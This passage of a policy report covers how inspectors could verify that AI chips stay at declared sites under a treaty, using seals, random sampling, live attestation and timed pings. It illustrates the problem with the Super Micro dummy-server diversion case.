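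A scanner could easily detect a server, which often weighs over 100 kilograms. But a single GPU module fits in a backpack, and someone could install it in an empty server elsewhere. Guards would have to search bags at the exit or use equipment that can detect the modules.

If a camera stops working or a seal breaks, the verifier loses what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of what has happened to the equipment. Georgia Tech gives the example of North Korea, which expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009 and left outsiders dependent on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Before replacing a broken seal, inspectors have to establish again that all the chips behind it are genuine and present, because a new seal doesn't restore the record.

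### Asking for named chips

Inspectors can fill some of these gaps by asking to see particular chips at short notice. The 24 to 48 hours proposed for delivering a chip to an embassy is too long for a treaty, which could instead give the host one hour to show inspectors the chip at its declared facility. The host could keep spare chips to use while inspectors examine the selected ones, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for exports.

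According to Baker, the IAEA's standard agreements required 24 hours' notice for certain nuclear inspections, but its stronger Additional Protocols cut this to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. With two hours' notice, a host could unplug a server at the hidden site and drive it back, but would have no time to install it. Inspectors should therefore ask to see the chip running.

### What a sample of 300 can find

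Inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of a facility's chips are missing, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so checking 300 finds at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. The table applies this arithmetic to 100,000 registered chips.

| Missing chips | Chance that checking 300 finds at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
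|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 16 | 5% | About 17,000 |

Sampling works well for detecting the diversion of thousands of chips but poorly for diversions near the draft treaty's 16-chip limit. Repeated sampling helps if the chips stay missing. Monthly samples of 300 would have about a 97 percent chance of detecting at least one of 100 missing chips within a year, but only a 44 percent chance if 16 were missing. Baker estimates that for a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would need to examine about 58,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 100,000.

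The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and spread the sample across many servers. Checking all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers would be quicker and would cover 304 chips. But if the host had removed whole servers, 1 percent of the total, that sample would have only a 32 percent chance of including a missing one.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If dummies replaced the missing 1 percent and inspectors recognized only half of the dummies they examined, the chance of detection would fall from 95 to 78 percent. If they recognized none, it would fall to zero.

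### The Super Micro dummies

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes such a deception. The March 2026 indictment accuses three people linked to Super Micro of selling servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China.

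Prosecutors say the group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff. An August 2025 audit took place at one of these warehouses. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them, but such footage can stop a deception only if someone outside the scheme watches it in time.

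The defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

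A larger sample wouldn't have helped inspectors who relied on the stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers only as an initial screen, then requesting cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. An inspector could do this with a trusted laptop connected to the server. A dummy without a working GPU couldn't provide the attestation. Stored servers would need temporary power, so inspectors might have to bring a generator or move a few servers to a test bench.

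Inspectors also have to confirm that the answer comes from the machine in front of them, because a dummy could contain a small radio that forwards the challenge to the real GPU. For a server on a test bench, they can disconnect all the other cables and block radio signals. In a working hall, they can switch off a chosen server and check that its eight GPUs, and no others, stop answering. This would interrupt the owner's work, but only a few servers would need the test on each visit.

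Attestation alone wouldn't expose a small device with a copied key. Inspectors could also run the fingerprint test by Tee and Happel, or give the server a heavy calculation and measure its power use. The small device might sign a number as an H100 would, but it couldn't do the same amount of work with the network disconnected.

### Pings and inspections compared

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed comparison of ways to track exported chips. It evaluates each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors a centralized system of timed pings, with physical inspections to investigate the resulting leads, and recommends that an independent organization run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

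Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods the team reviewed fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate random return requests as highly effective. CSET's caution seems more appropriate for a treaty, at least when the host has a day or two to return the chip.

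The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections never found more per dollar than pings did. CSET still says that pings have significant shortcomings that limit their value and have received too little attention. It expects pings to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, and Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added expense would deter. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best.

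That ranking probably doesn't hold for a few declared sites. Exported chips are scattered among many buyers, so inspectors spend much of their time and money reaching them. If a visit costs $20,000, checking a buyer's 100 chips costs $200 per chip, but checking 10,000 chips at a declared facility costs $2 per chip. Inspectors may also already be at the declared sites, since the draft treaty would initially give them continuing access.

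If a state moves chips 10 kilometers, pings accurate to 32 kilometers may not detect the move, however little the pings cost. An inspector who asks to see the chips can learn the same day that they are gone. Beacons at the facility would make frequent timing checks useful for detecting short moves, but inspectors would still have to install the beacons and check for copied keys.

CSET also expects pings to scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows. That advantage is smaller at declared sites, because 300 random checks are almost as likely to find a 1 percent loss among a million chips as among 10,000. To find a fixed number of missing chips, though, the sample has to grow with the total. The number of visits should be manageable in either case. Monthly inspections of 50 sites would mean 600 visits a year, while the IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300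 nuclear facilities in 2024.

### What each alarm should trigger

For exports, Avellar and Grunewald propose continuous delay checks, periodic video, and on-site inspections for high-risk cases or anomalies. A treaty could keep that order, but base inspectors at or near each site so they could respond much faster.

| Layer | What raises the alarm | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies about once an hour, never more than six hours apart | A chip stays silent or replies too late after several retries | The host has one hour to show an inspector the chip running |
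| Cameras and laser scanners at the exits | A server leaves without a matching repair or transport record | Inspectors find the server that day and check every chip from its hall |
| Seals on servers, crates and boxes of failed chips | A seal is broken without a matching record | Inspectors review the video and obtain live attestation from the chips behind the seal, or examine them if they can't run |
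| Monthly checks of 300 random chips at each site | A chip is missing, or a dummy is in its place | Inspectors control the exits and count every chip at the site |
| Searches for unregistered chips | Inspectors find one, or intelligence points to a hidden site | Inspectors visit the suspected place at short notice and trace where the chips came from |

If a network fault silences thousands of chips at once, inspectors can't visit each one within an hour. They should check the exits and a random sample of the chips while the host repairs the connection, then require every chip to respond. If the host says a silent chip has failed, an inspector should see it before it goes into its sealed box.

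A late or missing reply shouldn't count as a treaty violation by itself, but refusing inspectors access after the deadline should, even if they have no proof that a chip has moved. Otherwise, the host could dispute the alarm for a day while it returned the chips to the declared facility.
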